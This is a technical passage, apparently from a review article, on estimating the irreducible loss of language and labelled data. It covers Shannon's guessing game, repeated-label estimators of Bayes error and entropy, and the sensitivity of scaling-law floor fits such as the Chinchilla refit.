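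Cover and King had 12 people bet on 75 characters of the same Jefferson biography. Their losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character, and pooling the bets gave 1.25. On 220 characters from another book, two people scored 1.26 and 1.30. These samples are tiny, and if the loss per character has a standard deviation of 2 bits and the losses are roughly independent, 75 characters give a standard error of 0.23 bits. Larger betting experiments are difficult because the task is tedious. When Ren and colleagues tried the betting task online, most participants gave up before finishing.

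Another way to narrow the gap between Shannon's bounds is to have computer models with known entropy play the guessing game, then see where that entropy falls between the bounds computed from their guesses. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, concluded from such simulations that the entropy of English is at most 1.1 bits per character. This assumes that human guesses have the same relation to entropy as the models' guesses.

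### An estimate from the structure of stories

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving an entropy from the way texts divide into parts. Language models split each of 925 Reddit stories into at most a few coherent chunks, then split each chunk again, until most pieces were single tokens. The paper compares the resulting trees with random trees in which every possible division of a chunk into $K$ parts is equally likely. The chunk sizes matched best at $K = 4$, where the random trees have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. The language model Llama-3.3-70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token on the same stories.

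The agreement does not show that Llama is near its floor. If a fixed procedure turns each text into a tree, the entropy of the real trees is a lower bound on the entropy of the texts. But the 2.5 nats is the entropy of random trees that match the real ones only in their chunk sizes. Real chunks follow clauses and scenes, so their boundaries may be much more predictable. The random-tree model also leaves out word choice, syntax and knowledge of the world, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. They interpret the match as evidence that the tree structure accounts for much of the uncertainty in language. The match also held roughly for children's stories and poetry, each with its own $K$.

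### Have later models undercut the estimates?

The table compares these estimates with the code lengths of language models. The 2019 entry is Dai and colleagues' result for Transformer-XL, which Ren and colleagues cite. The last two entries are losses from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, converted from nats to bits per byte, which is nearly the same as bits per character for English.

| Source of the figure | Text | Characters and context | Bits per character | Kind of figure |
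|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | Jefferson biography | 27 characters, context of 100 | 0.6 to 1.3 | Upper bound, and a lower bound for an ideal guesser |
| Cover and King, 1978 | Jefferson biography | 27 characters, passage of 75 | 1.25 | Upper bound from pooled bets |
| Brown and colleagues, 1992 | Brown Corpus | 95 characters, context of two words | 1.75 | Upper bound |
| Takahira and colleagues, 2016 | Newspapers | Extrapolated text length | 1.32 | Extrapolation |
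| Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2018 | English | Extrapolated data and context | 1.12 | Extrapolation |
| Transformer-XL, 2019 | Wikipedia | 27 characters, context of several hundred | 1.08 | Upper bound |
| Ren and colleagues, 2019 | *Wall Street Journal* | 27 characters, context of up to 69 | 1.41 measured, 1.22 extrapolated | Upper bound, and an extrapolation from selected sessions |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 2026 | Reddit stories | Full text before each token | 0.9 to 1.2, at 3 to 4 characters per token | Upper bound |
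| GLM-4.5-Base, 2026 | C4 web pages | Up to 1,023 tokens | 0.60 | Upper bound, if none of the text leaked |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, 2026 | August 2026 web pages | Up to 1,023 tokens | 0.48 | Upper bound |

The extrapolated figures have not held up as estimates of the entropy of English in general. By 2019, Transformer-XL had reached a loss below both 1.32 and 1.12, and the best model in the table has a loss less than half of either figure. Someone who took 1.12 as the irreducible loss in 2018 would have calculated an excess of only 0.08 bits for a model with a loss of 1.20. If the irreducible loss of that text were 0.48 or lower, the excess would have been at least 0.72 bits.

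Differences between the texts could explain part of the drop, though. The larger character set matters little, since capital letters and spacing account for only 0.06 of the 1.75 bits in Brown and colleagues' model. Genre and difficulty matter more. The same models' losses differed by about 0.1 bits between C4 and the August pages, and Llama's loss on fiction is about twice DeepSeek's on web prose, although Llama is also an older model. A strict test would require a later model's loss to fall below an extrapolated figure for the same text.

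No result so far contradicts Shannon's lower bound of 0.6. DeepSeek's 0.48 is below it, but the model had much more context than the 100 characters Shannon's figure assumes. Shannon expected text to become more predictable once structure across paragraphs and chapters was included. Scheibner and colleagues found that their models' code lengths on C4 were within his bounds at 100 characters of context. A direct comparison would require scoring a current model on *Jefferson the Virginian* with the same amount of context, but the book may well be in the model's training data.

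## Labelling the same input more than once

Some datasets, unlike ordinary text corpora, have several independent outcomes for the same input, usually because many annotators labelled the same image. The disagreement among these labels directly shows how unpredictable the outcome is. Two labels per input are enough for an unbiased estimate of the irreducible squared error, and if the labels are binary, they also give upper and lower bounds on the irreducible log loss.

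### How often two labels disagree

Suppose a label is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A predictor that gives 1 a probability of $q$ has an expected squared error of

$$
\mathbb{E}[(y-q)^2] = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2.
$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the irreducible squared error, and $(p-q)^2$ is the excess. Two independent labels for the same input disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, because either one can be the 1, so the irreducible squared error is half the disagreement rate. This holds for each input, so it also holds on average over inputs with different values of $p$, without estimating $p$ for any of them.

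Two flips of the 0.7 coin differ 42 per cent of the time, so the irreducible squared error is half that, 0.21. A predictor that outputs 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.22, an excess of 0.01. With two labels for each of 10,000 inputs and a disagreement rate of 0.42, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 0.21 estimate is about ±0.005. This margin does not depend on how complicated the inputs are.

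*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a set of X-ray scans for which a model predicts a 50 per cent chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that the patient needs a cast and half that the patient doesn't. If one doctor labels each scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree on half the scans if all are ambiguous and on none if all are clear.

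Repeated labels also measure a predictor's excess squared error. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent labels for the same input, then

$$
\mathbb{E}[(y_1-q)(y_2-q)] = (p-q)^2.
$$

The average of this product over many inputs is an unbiased estimate of the excess. An estimate near zero with a small margin of error is evidence that the predictor is nearly optimal. Getting this evidence requires more than one outcome per input.

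### Why log loss is harder

Suppose an estimator looks at $m$ labels for one input, of which $k$ are 1, and returns $g(k)$. Its expected value is

$$
\sum_{k=0}^m g(k)\binom{m}{k}p^k(1-p)^{m-k},
$$

which is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $m$. The irreducible squared error $p(1-p)$ is a polynomial of degree two, so two labels are enough. Entropy is not a polynomial, because its slope becomes infinite as $p$ approaches zero. No fixed number of labels can therefore give an unbiased estimate of it. Adding more inputs does not help, since the small-sample bias at each input does not average out.

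The disagreement rate still bounds the average entropy of a binary label. Let $V$ be the average of $p(1-p)$. Because entropy is a concave function of $p(1-p)$, the average entropy for a given $V$ is lowest when each input's label is either certain or a fair coin flip, and highest when all inputs have the same $p(1-p)$. If $V$ is 0.21, the average entropy is between 0.582 and 0.611 nats. If $V$ is 0.01, it is between 0.028 and 0.056 nats, so the upper bound is about twice the lower.

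Similar limits apply to the excess log loss:

$$
2(p-q)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \;\le\; \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.
$$

The lower limit is Pinsker's inequality, and the upper limit follows from $\ln t \le t-1$. For the predictor at 0.6, the limits are 0.020 and 0.042 nats, and the true excess is 0.0216. An analyst can estimate the upper limit by dividing each product $(y_1-q)(y_2-q)$ by $q(1-q)$ before averaging. This estimate is noisy when predictions are confident. If $q$ is 0.001, one input labelled 1 both times adds about 1,000 to the sum.

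More labels per input tighten the earlier lower bound on entropy, the chance that two draws differ. Expanding $-\ln p$ as a series gives, for any number of possible labels,

$$
H(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac1j\sum_y p(y)\bigl(1-p(y)\bigr)^j.
$$

The inner sum is the chance that one label matches none of $j$ others, and $j+1$ labels are enough to estimate it without bias. No term is negative, so cutting the series short gives a lower bound on the entropy. For the 0.7 coin, the bound rises from 0.42 nats with two labels to 0.585 with five and 0.608 with ten.

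### The lowest possible error rate

Research on classifiers usually reports error rates instead of log loss. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. For a binary label, it is the average of $\min(p, 1-p)$, which is 0.3 for the 0.7 coin. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates it by replacing $p$ with a soft label, a number between 0 and 1 such as the fraction of annotators who chose a class. The method does not need the inputs, so a hospital could use it without sharing patients' records.

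The estimate is too low on average when the soft labels come from only a few annotators. A fair coin has a Bayes error of 0.5, but two labels per input give an average estimate of 0.25, and one label always gives zero. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that with $m$ labels per input, this bias shrinks like $1/m$ when $p$ is well away from 0.5 and like $1/\sqrt m$ when it is near 0.5. For the 0.7 coin, the bias with 50 labels is at most 0.0105.

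| Dataset | Inputs | Labels per input |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 photographs | 47 to 63 |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 10,000 pictures of clothing | 53 to 79 |
| ChaosNLI | 4,645 language-inference questions | 100 |

Ishida and colleagues turned CIFAR-10H into two-class problems, such as animals versus artifacts, and compared the estimated Bayes error with the test errors of several classifiers on the original CIFAR-10 labels. The best classifier, a Vision Transformer, had an error below the estimate. They first suspected that it had overfitted to the test set, but its error was also below the estimate on a new set of images.

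The more likely explanation is that the two sets of labels were produced differently. The original labels came from search terms, and people then checked them. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and had to choose among ten classes, which made them less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer against labels sampled from CIFAR-10H, its error was at or slightly above the floor. On Fashion-MNIST-H, a smaller network had an error of 3.85 per cent against an estimated floor of 3.48 per cent.

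A classifier at the Bayes error can still have a high log loss, because the error rate depends only on which class gets the highest probability. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, a predictor that assigns heads a probability of 0.99 has the lowest possible error rate, but its log loss is 1.389 nats, which is 0.778 nats above the minimum.

The bias also matters when the floor is very low. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Ushio and colleagues show that the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points. The earlier bound was over 40 points, but even the new one is more than five times the Vision Transformer's error of 0.05 per cent.

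### Correcting distorted soft labels

Ushio and colleagues correct soft labels that are systematically too cautious or too confident by comparing them with one real label per input. The corrected labels have to be calibrated, meaning that among inputs with a soft label of 0.8, about 80 per cent have a real label of 1. Calibration alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate. If half the inputs are certain to have a label of 1 and the other half are certain to have a label of 0, a soft label of 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.5 when the true value is zero.

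They recommend isotonic calibration, which sorts the inputs by soft label and fits the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities with the smallest squared error against the real labels. If the original soft labels rank the inputs in the true order of $p$, the estimate converges to the Bayes error. If the ranking is wrong, the method pools inputs with different probabilities and converges to a value that is too high, so without the ranking assumption a large sample gives only an upper bound.

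Ishida and colleagues used calibrated reviewer scores to estimate the Bayes error for predicting whether ICLR, a machine learning conference, accepted a paper. Their estimates ranged from 6.8 to 9.6 per cent, depending on the year. This is roughly the lowest error rate possible using only the average score, and someone who also reads the paper might do better.

Ushio and colleagues compared calibration methods with FeeBee, a test that replaces a known share of the labels with random ones and checks whether the estimated floor rises accordingly. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most datasets, while beta calibration, which fits a parametric curve, scored over 30 times worse on Fashion-MNIST. FeeBee penalizes only estimates outside a known range, so it cannot rank two estimates that both lie between zero and the error of the best known classifier.

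### Predicting pairs of labels

Averages over a dataset do not show which predictions are wrong. To find out, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict two independent labels for the same input in *Experts Don't Cheat*. If the model already gives the true probability of each label, giving it the first label cannot improve its prediction of the second. Any improvement therefore indicates an error in the original prediction.

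Suppose half of all coins land heads with probability 0.9 and half with 0.1, and a model cannot tell them apart. It predicts 0.5 for the first flip. After seeing heads, it should predict 0.82 for the second, because the coin is probably one that favours heads. Johnson and colleagues estimate the squared error of the original prediction as

$$
\hat V(y\mid x) = \hat p(y\mid x)\,\bigl[\hat p(y\mid y,x) - \hat p(y\mid x)\bigr],
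$$

where $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ is the probability of a second $y$ after a first. Here it is $0.5 \times (0.82-0.5) = 0.16$, the square of the distance from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1. For a fair coin it is zero.

If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the average $\hat V$ equals the average squared error. For inputs with a $\hat V$ of 0.0005, at least 95 per cent of the true probabilities are within 0.1 of the prediction. This guarantee covers a share of inputs, so the prediction for any particular input could still be off by more than 0.1. For binary labels, Johnson and colleagues show how to widen the intervals using held-out pairs, so that the guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated.

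They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, using 5,000 images for training and validation and 5,000 for evaluation. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares estimated with actual squared errors, summed over classes.

| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair-prediction model | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
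| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Assuming that labels are never random | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The model had not learned digit 2,506, and the probability it gave to a statement that this digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N rose about tenfold once it had seen the same statement as a first answer. If pair predictions are calibrated, the ratio of the probability before to the probability after, averaged over generated statements, limits the share that are false. This limit generally held. However, a calibrated model's ratio cannot exceed 1, and for some malformed statements the ratio was 10,000 or more, so calibration over pairs of whole sentences is a strong assumption.

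### Higher-order calibration

Pairs of labels for the same input determine the average and variance of the true probabilities within a group of inputs that a model treats alike. These are enough to estimate the irreducible squared error, but not the entropy, so Ahdritz and colleagues consider models that predict the whole distribution of true probabilities within each group. A model is higher-order calibrated if this predicted distribution is correct.

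For the coins that a model cannot tell apart, the correct distribution puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The average entropy of the coins is 0.325 nats, which is irreducible, and the remaining 0.368 nats is excess log loss. If the coins were all fair, all 0.693 nats would be irreducible. Higher-order calibration guarantees that this split is correct on average within each group, without assumptions about the source.

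Nobody observes the true probabilities, so the model has to learn from $k$ labels per input. The resulting error shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, and two labels are enough for the squared-error version. Ahdritz and colleagues give a way to add this calibration to an existing model, which they tested on image classification, where there are few classes. The amount of data it needs grows like the number of classes to the power $k$, which is 100,000 for ten classes and five labels per input.

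### When repeated labels mislead

All these methods need repeated labels from the source the predictor is meant to predict. Ten doctors can judge the same scan, but if the target is whether the patient recovers, there is only one outcome to observe, and it can be uncertain even when all ten expect recovery. Annotators can also add randomness. If 2 per cent of answers in a two-class task are random clicks, an image with one obvious label has an estimated Bayes error of 1 per cent, 20 times the Vision Transformer's error on CIFAR-10. Ishida and colleagues discarded answers from workers who labelled a batch of ten images in under 30 seconds.

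The labels also have to be independent. Suppose that 20 per cent of the time, the second label for the 0.7 coin copies the first. The disagreement rate falls from 0.42 to 0.336, so the estimated floor falls from 0.21 to 0.168. The estimated excess loss of a predictor that outputs 0.6 rises from 0.01 to 0.052, which makes a good predictor look much worse than it is.

Anything the two labels share counts as information a better predictor could have. Johnson and colleagues use this deliberately in a game where agents cross a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. Their model learned from pairs of expert routes that avoided the same patch, but the patch was included in the model's input only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake. If the two routes had come from games with different patches, the patch's location would have counted as irreducible randomness.

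### Many people continuing the same sentence

Psycholinguists collect repeated outcomes for text with the cloze task, in which people read the start of a sentence and guess the next word. A word's cloze probability, as *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) defines it, is the proportion of guesses that match it. The data cover little text. One set, used in *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020), has guesses from 272 people for 16 sentences, or roughly 25 guesses per word. With 25 guesses, a word with a true probability of 1 per cent has a 78 per cent chance of never appearing. Language models predict reading effort better than cloze data do, and Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, attribute part of this advantage to the low resolution of cloze data.

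Language models also predict cloze answers poorly. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) found that most of the models it tested, which included GPT-2 and Pythia, gave people's answers probabilities several orders of magnitude too low. If a model gives a word a probability of 0.0001 when 10 per cent of people choose it, the model's excess loss in predicting people's answers is at least 0.6 nats in that context. According to *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), larger Pythia models match people's answers better. These results don't measure excess loss on ordinary text, because a reader's guess is not a second sample of what the author would write.

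If writers chose words the way readers guess them, cloze data could give a useful lower bound on the entropy of text. The analyst would pick random positions in new documents and ask several people for the next word. With two answers per position, the bound can be at most 1 nat per word, or about 0.18 nats per byte at 5.5 characters per word. With 25 answers, the series above can give a bound of up to 3.8 nats per word, or 0.69 per byte, so it could in principle reach the best measured loss of 0.334. Each person would have to read as much context as the model, and the analyst would have to correct misspellings, which would otherwise count as disagreements.

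The assumption that authors and readers choose words in the same way is partly testable. If it holds, readers should match the author's actual word as often as they match each other. If the two rates differ, the bound applies only to readers' guesses.

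## Fitting a loss curve and reading off its floor

Very little text comes with repeated outcomes, so researchers usually estimate its irreducible loss by extrapolating. They train models of increasing size, fit a curve to the losses and take the curve's constant term, the fitted floor, as the loss that an infinitely large model with infinite data would reach. This estimate may be above or below the true irreducible loss. Even if the curve has the right shape, an error of a few thousandths of a nat in the measured losses can move the floor by several hundredths, which is more than the estimated excess loss of the best current models.

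### The procedure

The usual curve comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on Chinchilla:

$$
L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.
$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, the third is the loss due to limited data, and $E$ is the floor.

1. Choose a grid of model sizes and data amounts. Vary them separately, because if $D$ always rises in step with $N$, the fit cannot tell the two terms apart.
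2. Train a model for each combination. Tune the learning rate at each size, and let the learning-rate schedule finish at that run's own $D$.
3. Measure every model's held-out loss on the same text.
4. Fit the five parameters by minimizing the Huber loss of the errors in $\ln L$. The Huber loss squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, which limits the influence of a few bad runs.
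5. Repeat the fit from many starting points and keep the best result.
6. Read off $E$. Then refit the curve to bootstrap samples of the runs to see how much $E$ varies.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) applied steps 4 to 6 to losses from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, without training any models of their own. They used 4,500 starting points and 4,000 bootstrap samples.

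Step 5 matters because the search often stops at the wrong parameter values. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tested several fitting methods on noise-free losses calculated from known curves. A standard optimizer searching over all five parameters gave values of $E$ that were off by up to 2.2 per cent with exact gradients, and by more than 100 per cent with estimated ones. For a floor of 1.69 nats per token, 2.2 per cent is 0.037 nats.

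For any fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the curve is linear in $E$, $A$ and $B$, so least squares gives those three exactly and the optimizer only has to search over the two exponents. In Open Athena's tests, this method recovered $E$ to within one part in a billion. It removes the optimizer's error, but not the error from noisy losses.

Many laboratories use a different method, Approach 2, which cannot give a floor. For each compute budget, it fits a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size and records the size where the parabola is lowest. These sizes show how fast the best model size grows with compute, and that growth rate depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$.

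### Why the floor is poorly determined

A higher floor with a steeper exponent fits almost as well as a lower floor with a shallower one. The table gives the loss in nats per byte for three curves, where $n$ is the number of parameters in billions and the data term is left out.

| $n$ | $0.26 + 0.241\,n^{-0.20}$ | $0.30 + 0.200\,n^{-0.25}$ | $0.33 + 0.169\,n^{-0.305}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
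| 1 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.470 | 0.468 | 0.467 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| 100 | 0.356 | 0.363 | 0.371 |
| 1,000 | 0.321 | 0.336 | 0.351 |

From 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the curves differ by at most 0.003 nats. Yet the excess loss of the 8-billion-parameter model is 0.159 under the first curve and 0.090 under the third. Telling the curves apart with any confidence would require a model more than ten times larger.

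Differences of 0.003 are hard to detect because training is noisy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character-level models that differed only in their random seed, and for most sizes the standard deviation of their losses was between 0.0002 and 0.0016 nats per byte.

With only three models, we can solve for the floor exactly and see how it magnifies errors. Suppose each model is larger than the previous one by the same factor, with losses $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. A power law plus a constant passes through all three if

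$$
E = L_3 - \frac{(L_2 - L_3)^2}{(L_1 - L_2) - (L_2 - L_3)}.
$$

The denominator is the difference between two successive improvements, which is small when the curve bends slowly. For the middle curve in the table, the improvements between 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters are 0.0697 and 0.0493, and the formula gives the correct floor of 0.30. If the loss of the middle model is 0.002 too high, the formula gives 0.259, and if the loss of the largest model is 0.002 too high, it gives 0.321. An error of 0.002 in either loss therefore moves the estimated floor by 10 to 20 times as much.

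A wider range of sizes makes the estimated floor much less sensitive to errors in the measured losses. At 0.5, 8 and 128 billion parameters, an error of 0.002 in the middle loss lowers the estimated floor by 0.009, compared with 0.041 for the narrower range. More runs also help, because their errors partly cancel, but only if the errors are independent. An error that grows steadily with model size, such as one from a badly chosen learning rate, does not average out.

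The same trade-off appears when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fit the curve to 78 combinations of model size and data for their character-level models. With the floor set at 0.593 bits per byte, the typical error of the fit was 0.0193 bits. Raising the floor to 0.638 increased the error only to 0.0200. When they let the optimizer choose the floor, the error was 0.0191, but the fit was slightly worse at predicting the loss for model sizes left out of it. In a related fit to 35 combinations, the same increase in the floor raised the exponent for model size from 0.187 to 0.199.

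### Chinchilla's two floors

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and reported a floor of 1.69 nats per token. Arora and Goyal's version of the curve has a floor of 1.61. Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish the models' losses, so Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed them from a figure in the paper. Each dot's position showed a model's size and training compute, and its colour showed the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so each reconstructed loss was precise only to about 0.01 nats.

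Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs and left out five in which large models had very little training data and unusually high losses. Their fit to the remaining 240 gave a floor of 1.8172 nats per token. The size term had $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$, and the data term had $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The new floor is 0.124 nats above the original, about four times the new estimate's standard error of 0.03.

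They found two reasons for the discrepancy. First, the published exponent for data was rounded to 0.28, while comments in the paper's source files gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 makes the data term about 13 per cent too large. Second, Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the optimizer stop before it reached the best fit.

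Early stopping also explains why the original confidence intervals were so narrow. When Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the curve to resampled data, the optimizer stopped close to its starting point each time, so the refits agreed with one another. The intervals were for the exponents that determine how to divide compute between model size and data, not for the floor. One ran from 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

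The Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so we can calculate its excess loss by adding the size and data terms of each curve.

| Fit | Floor | Size term | Data term | Excess (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
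| Besiroglu and colleagues, outliers kept | 1.89 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

As the floor rises, the size term hardly changes, but the exponent for data rises from 0.28 to 0.45 and the data term shrinks to a quarter of its original value. This also affects practical decisions, since doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower its loss by 0.025 nats under the unrounded original curve but by only 0.017 under the refit.

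A standard error of 0.03 gives a 95 per cent interval for the floor of about 1.76 to 1.88. If Chinchilla's loss is the 1.974 nats predicted by the refitted curve, its excess over the floor is between about 0.10 and 0.22. But including the five outliers raises the estimated floor to 1.89, just outside that interval. The interval covers only the variation from resampling the 240 runs, and the choice of runs affected the estimate at least as much.

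### One floor for five model families

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made the most recent of these estimates, for the August 2026 web text in the earlier table of held-out losses. They fitted a single floor to five families of models at once. Each of their 28 data points, which they call settings, is the average loss of two or more models of similar size.

| Family | Settings | Parameters | Training data |
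|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3 | 70 to 405 million | 300 billion tokens at every size |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 5 | 76 million to 1.28 billion | More for larger models |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 4 | 191 million to 1.28 billion | More for larger models |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 5 | 543 million to 14.8 billion | Differs between the two generations |
| Delphi | 11 | 447 million to 9.7 billion | From 1.2 to 160 billion tokens |

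DataDecide is a set of models built to compare training corpora. Dolma is a mixture of web pages, books, code and other text. Delphi comes from Marin, a community project that trained three models with different random seeds at each of 11 sizes.

For a model of size $N$ in family $g$, the fitted curve is

$$
\hat L = E + A_g N^{-\alpha_g} + c_g N^{-\gamma_g}.
$$

The last term is the ensemble spread, the amount by which pooling the predictions of several models lowers their loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread directly, fitted $c_g$ and $\gamma_g$ first without using the floor, and then held those values fixed. This left 11 unknowns: a coefficient $A_g$ and an exponent $\alpha_g$ for each of the five families, and the floor that all five share.

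To find out which floors are compatible with the losses, they used a method called profiling:

1. Fix the floor at a candidate value.
2. Refit the other ten parameters to give them the best chance of compensating.
3. Record the remaining error, which is a weighted sum of squared errors in the logarithm of the loss.
4. Repeat for other candidate values, and find the lowest error overall.
5. Keep every floor whose error is at most 1.26 times the lowest.

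The factor of 1.26 comes from a standard statistical test at the 95 per cent level, with 28 settings and 11 parameters. Profiling suits this problem because it allows for the trade-off between the floor and the exponents. An interval computed with the exponents fixed at their best-fit values would be much too narrow.

The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte, and the profile included values from 0.260 to 0.352. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss of 0.334 on the same text is an upper bound on the irreducible loss, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cut the range off there. This removed about a fifth of the range, which the fit alone could not exclude.

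| Assumed floor | Excess of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base (nats per byte) | Share of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 0.074 | 22% |
| 0.317 | 0.016 | 5% |
| 0.334 | 0 | 0% |

The model's excess loss could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.074 nats per byte. The zero comes from the cut-off and is not evidence that the model is optimal. At the upper end, more than a fifth of its loss would be avoidable.

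### What the range leaves out

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call their result a sensitivity range because the statistical test behind it assumes independent errors of similar size. They weighted each Delphi setting by how much of the range of sizes it covers, rather than by how precisely they knew its loss. The sensitivity range also takes the fitted spread as given.

The curve has no separate term for training data. In Delphi and DataDecide, larger models also had more data, so the size term can absorb some of the data's effect. Every Pythia model had 300 billion tokens, so as model size increased, the loss would approach a limit above the true floor, set by those tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla curve gives a data term of 0.13 nats per token for that much data, or roughly 0.03 per byte. Treating this limit as the common floor would raise the estimate.

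The effect of limited data can be much larger for small models. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a loss curve to their character-level models with the data fixed at 8.5 billion bytes, the curve levelled off at 0.657 nats per byte, compared with the floor of 0.411 they assumed for unlimited data.

No family covers a wide range of sizes. The largest Qwen pair is 27 times the size of the smallest, and for Pythia the ratio is less than six. Delphi has the most influence, with 11 of the 28 settings and 39 per cent of the total weight, and its sizes span a factor of 22. The three-model example, which spans a factor of 16, shows how much small errors can matter over such a range. Fitting one shared floor to five families reduces the problem only if all five approach the same floor, which is doubtful when they were trained on different kinds of text.

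Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results for C4 suggest that a fitted floor can be too high. An earlier extrapolation had put the floor at 0.4365 nats per byte, but GLM-4.5-Base and DeepSeek-V3-Base both have lower losses, so subtracting the floor gives a negative excess for each. Leaked text may explain the low losses, so they do not prove that the extrapolated floor was wrong.

### Choices that move the floor

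Fits of the same curve can differ because of choices that papers often don't report. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and refitted curves to three collections of training runs, changing one choice at a time. They mainly report how these choices changed the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, not how they changed the floor $E$. A choice that changes the fitted exponents will usually change the floor too, because a change in one can offset a change in the other, but their results do not show by how much.

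Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier formula in 2020 that has no constant term. Its loss tends to zero as model size and data grow, so anyone who uses it is assuming a floor of zero. When Li and colleagues tried to fit this formula, the best amount of training data consistently came out as a single data point.

Less drastic changes to the curve's form are harder to judge from the losses. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared an ordinary power law with the sum of two power laws. On ten Pythia models, the typical errors were 0.0056 and 0.0061 nats per byte, and neither form was consistently better at predicting the losses of model sizes left out of the fit. The choice still affects the floor, because when two curves match the same losses, the one that falls more slowly beyond the largest model usually has a lower floor.

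The estimated floor depends on how much weight the fit gives each run. Squared errors give outliers a large influence, while absolute errors and the Huber loss limit it. Li and colleagues found that this choice mattered somewhat less than most others, although the recommended amounts of data still varied widely. Leaving out a run gives it a weight of zero, and leaving out the five outliers in the Chinchilla data moved the estimated floor by 0.07 nats.

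Some researchers take logarithms and fit a straight line. Li and colleagues advise against this because it exaggerates errors at small values. The method also requires a value for the floor $E$ in advance, because $\ln(L-E)$ is linear in $\ln N$ only when $E$ is correct.

When Li and colleagues restricted their fit to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters, the ratio they predicted for large models changed substantially. Yet most of the papers they surveyed trained only models below 1 billion parameters, and just 13 of the 51 went beyond 2 billion. Very small models also may not follow the same power law as larger ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded the two smallest DataDecide sizes from their spread fits because the slope changes there.

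The best learning rate depends on model size. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it was 0.004 for models with 12 million parameters and 0.001 for models with 1 billion. Using one rate for every size substantially changed the fitted curves. A rate that suits small models raises the losses of large ones, which makes the curve appear to level off early. In the three-model example, overstating the largest model's loss by 0.002 raised the estimated floor by 0.021.

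The learning rate usually falls near the end of training, and much of the final improvement comes then. A checkpoint saved before this period therefore has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was planned to end at that point. Several of the DataDecide checkpoints in the shared-floor fit were saved before the scheduled end of training. For their own character-level models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoided the problem by copying the model at each data budget, finishing the schedule on the copy, and then continuing to train the original.

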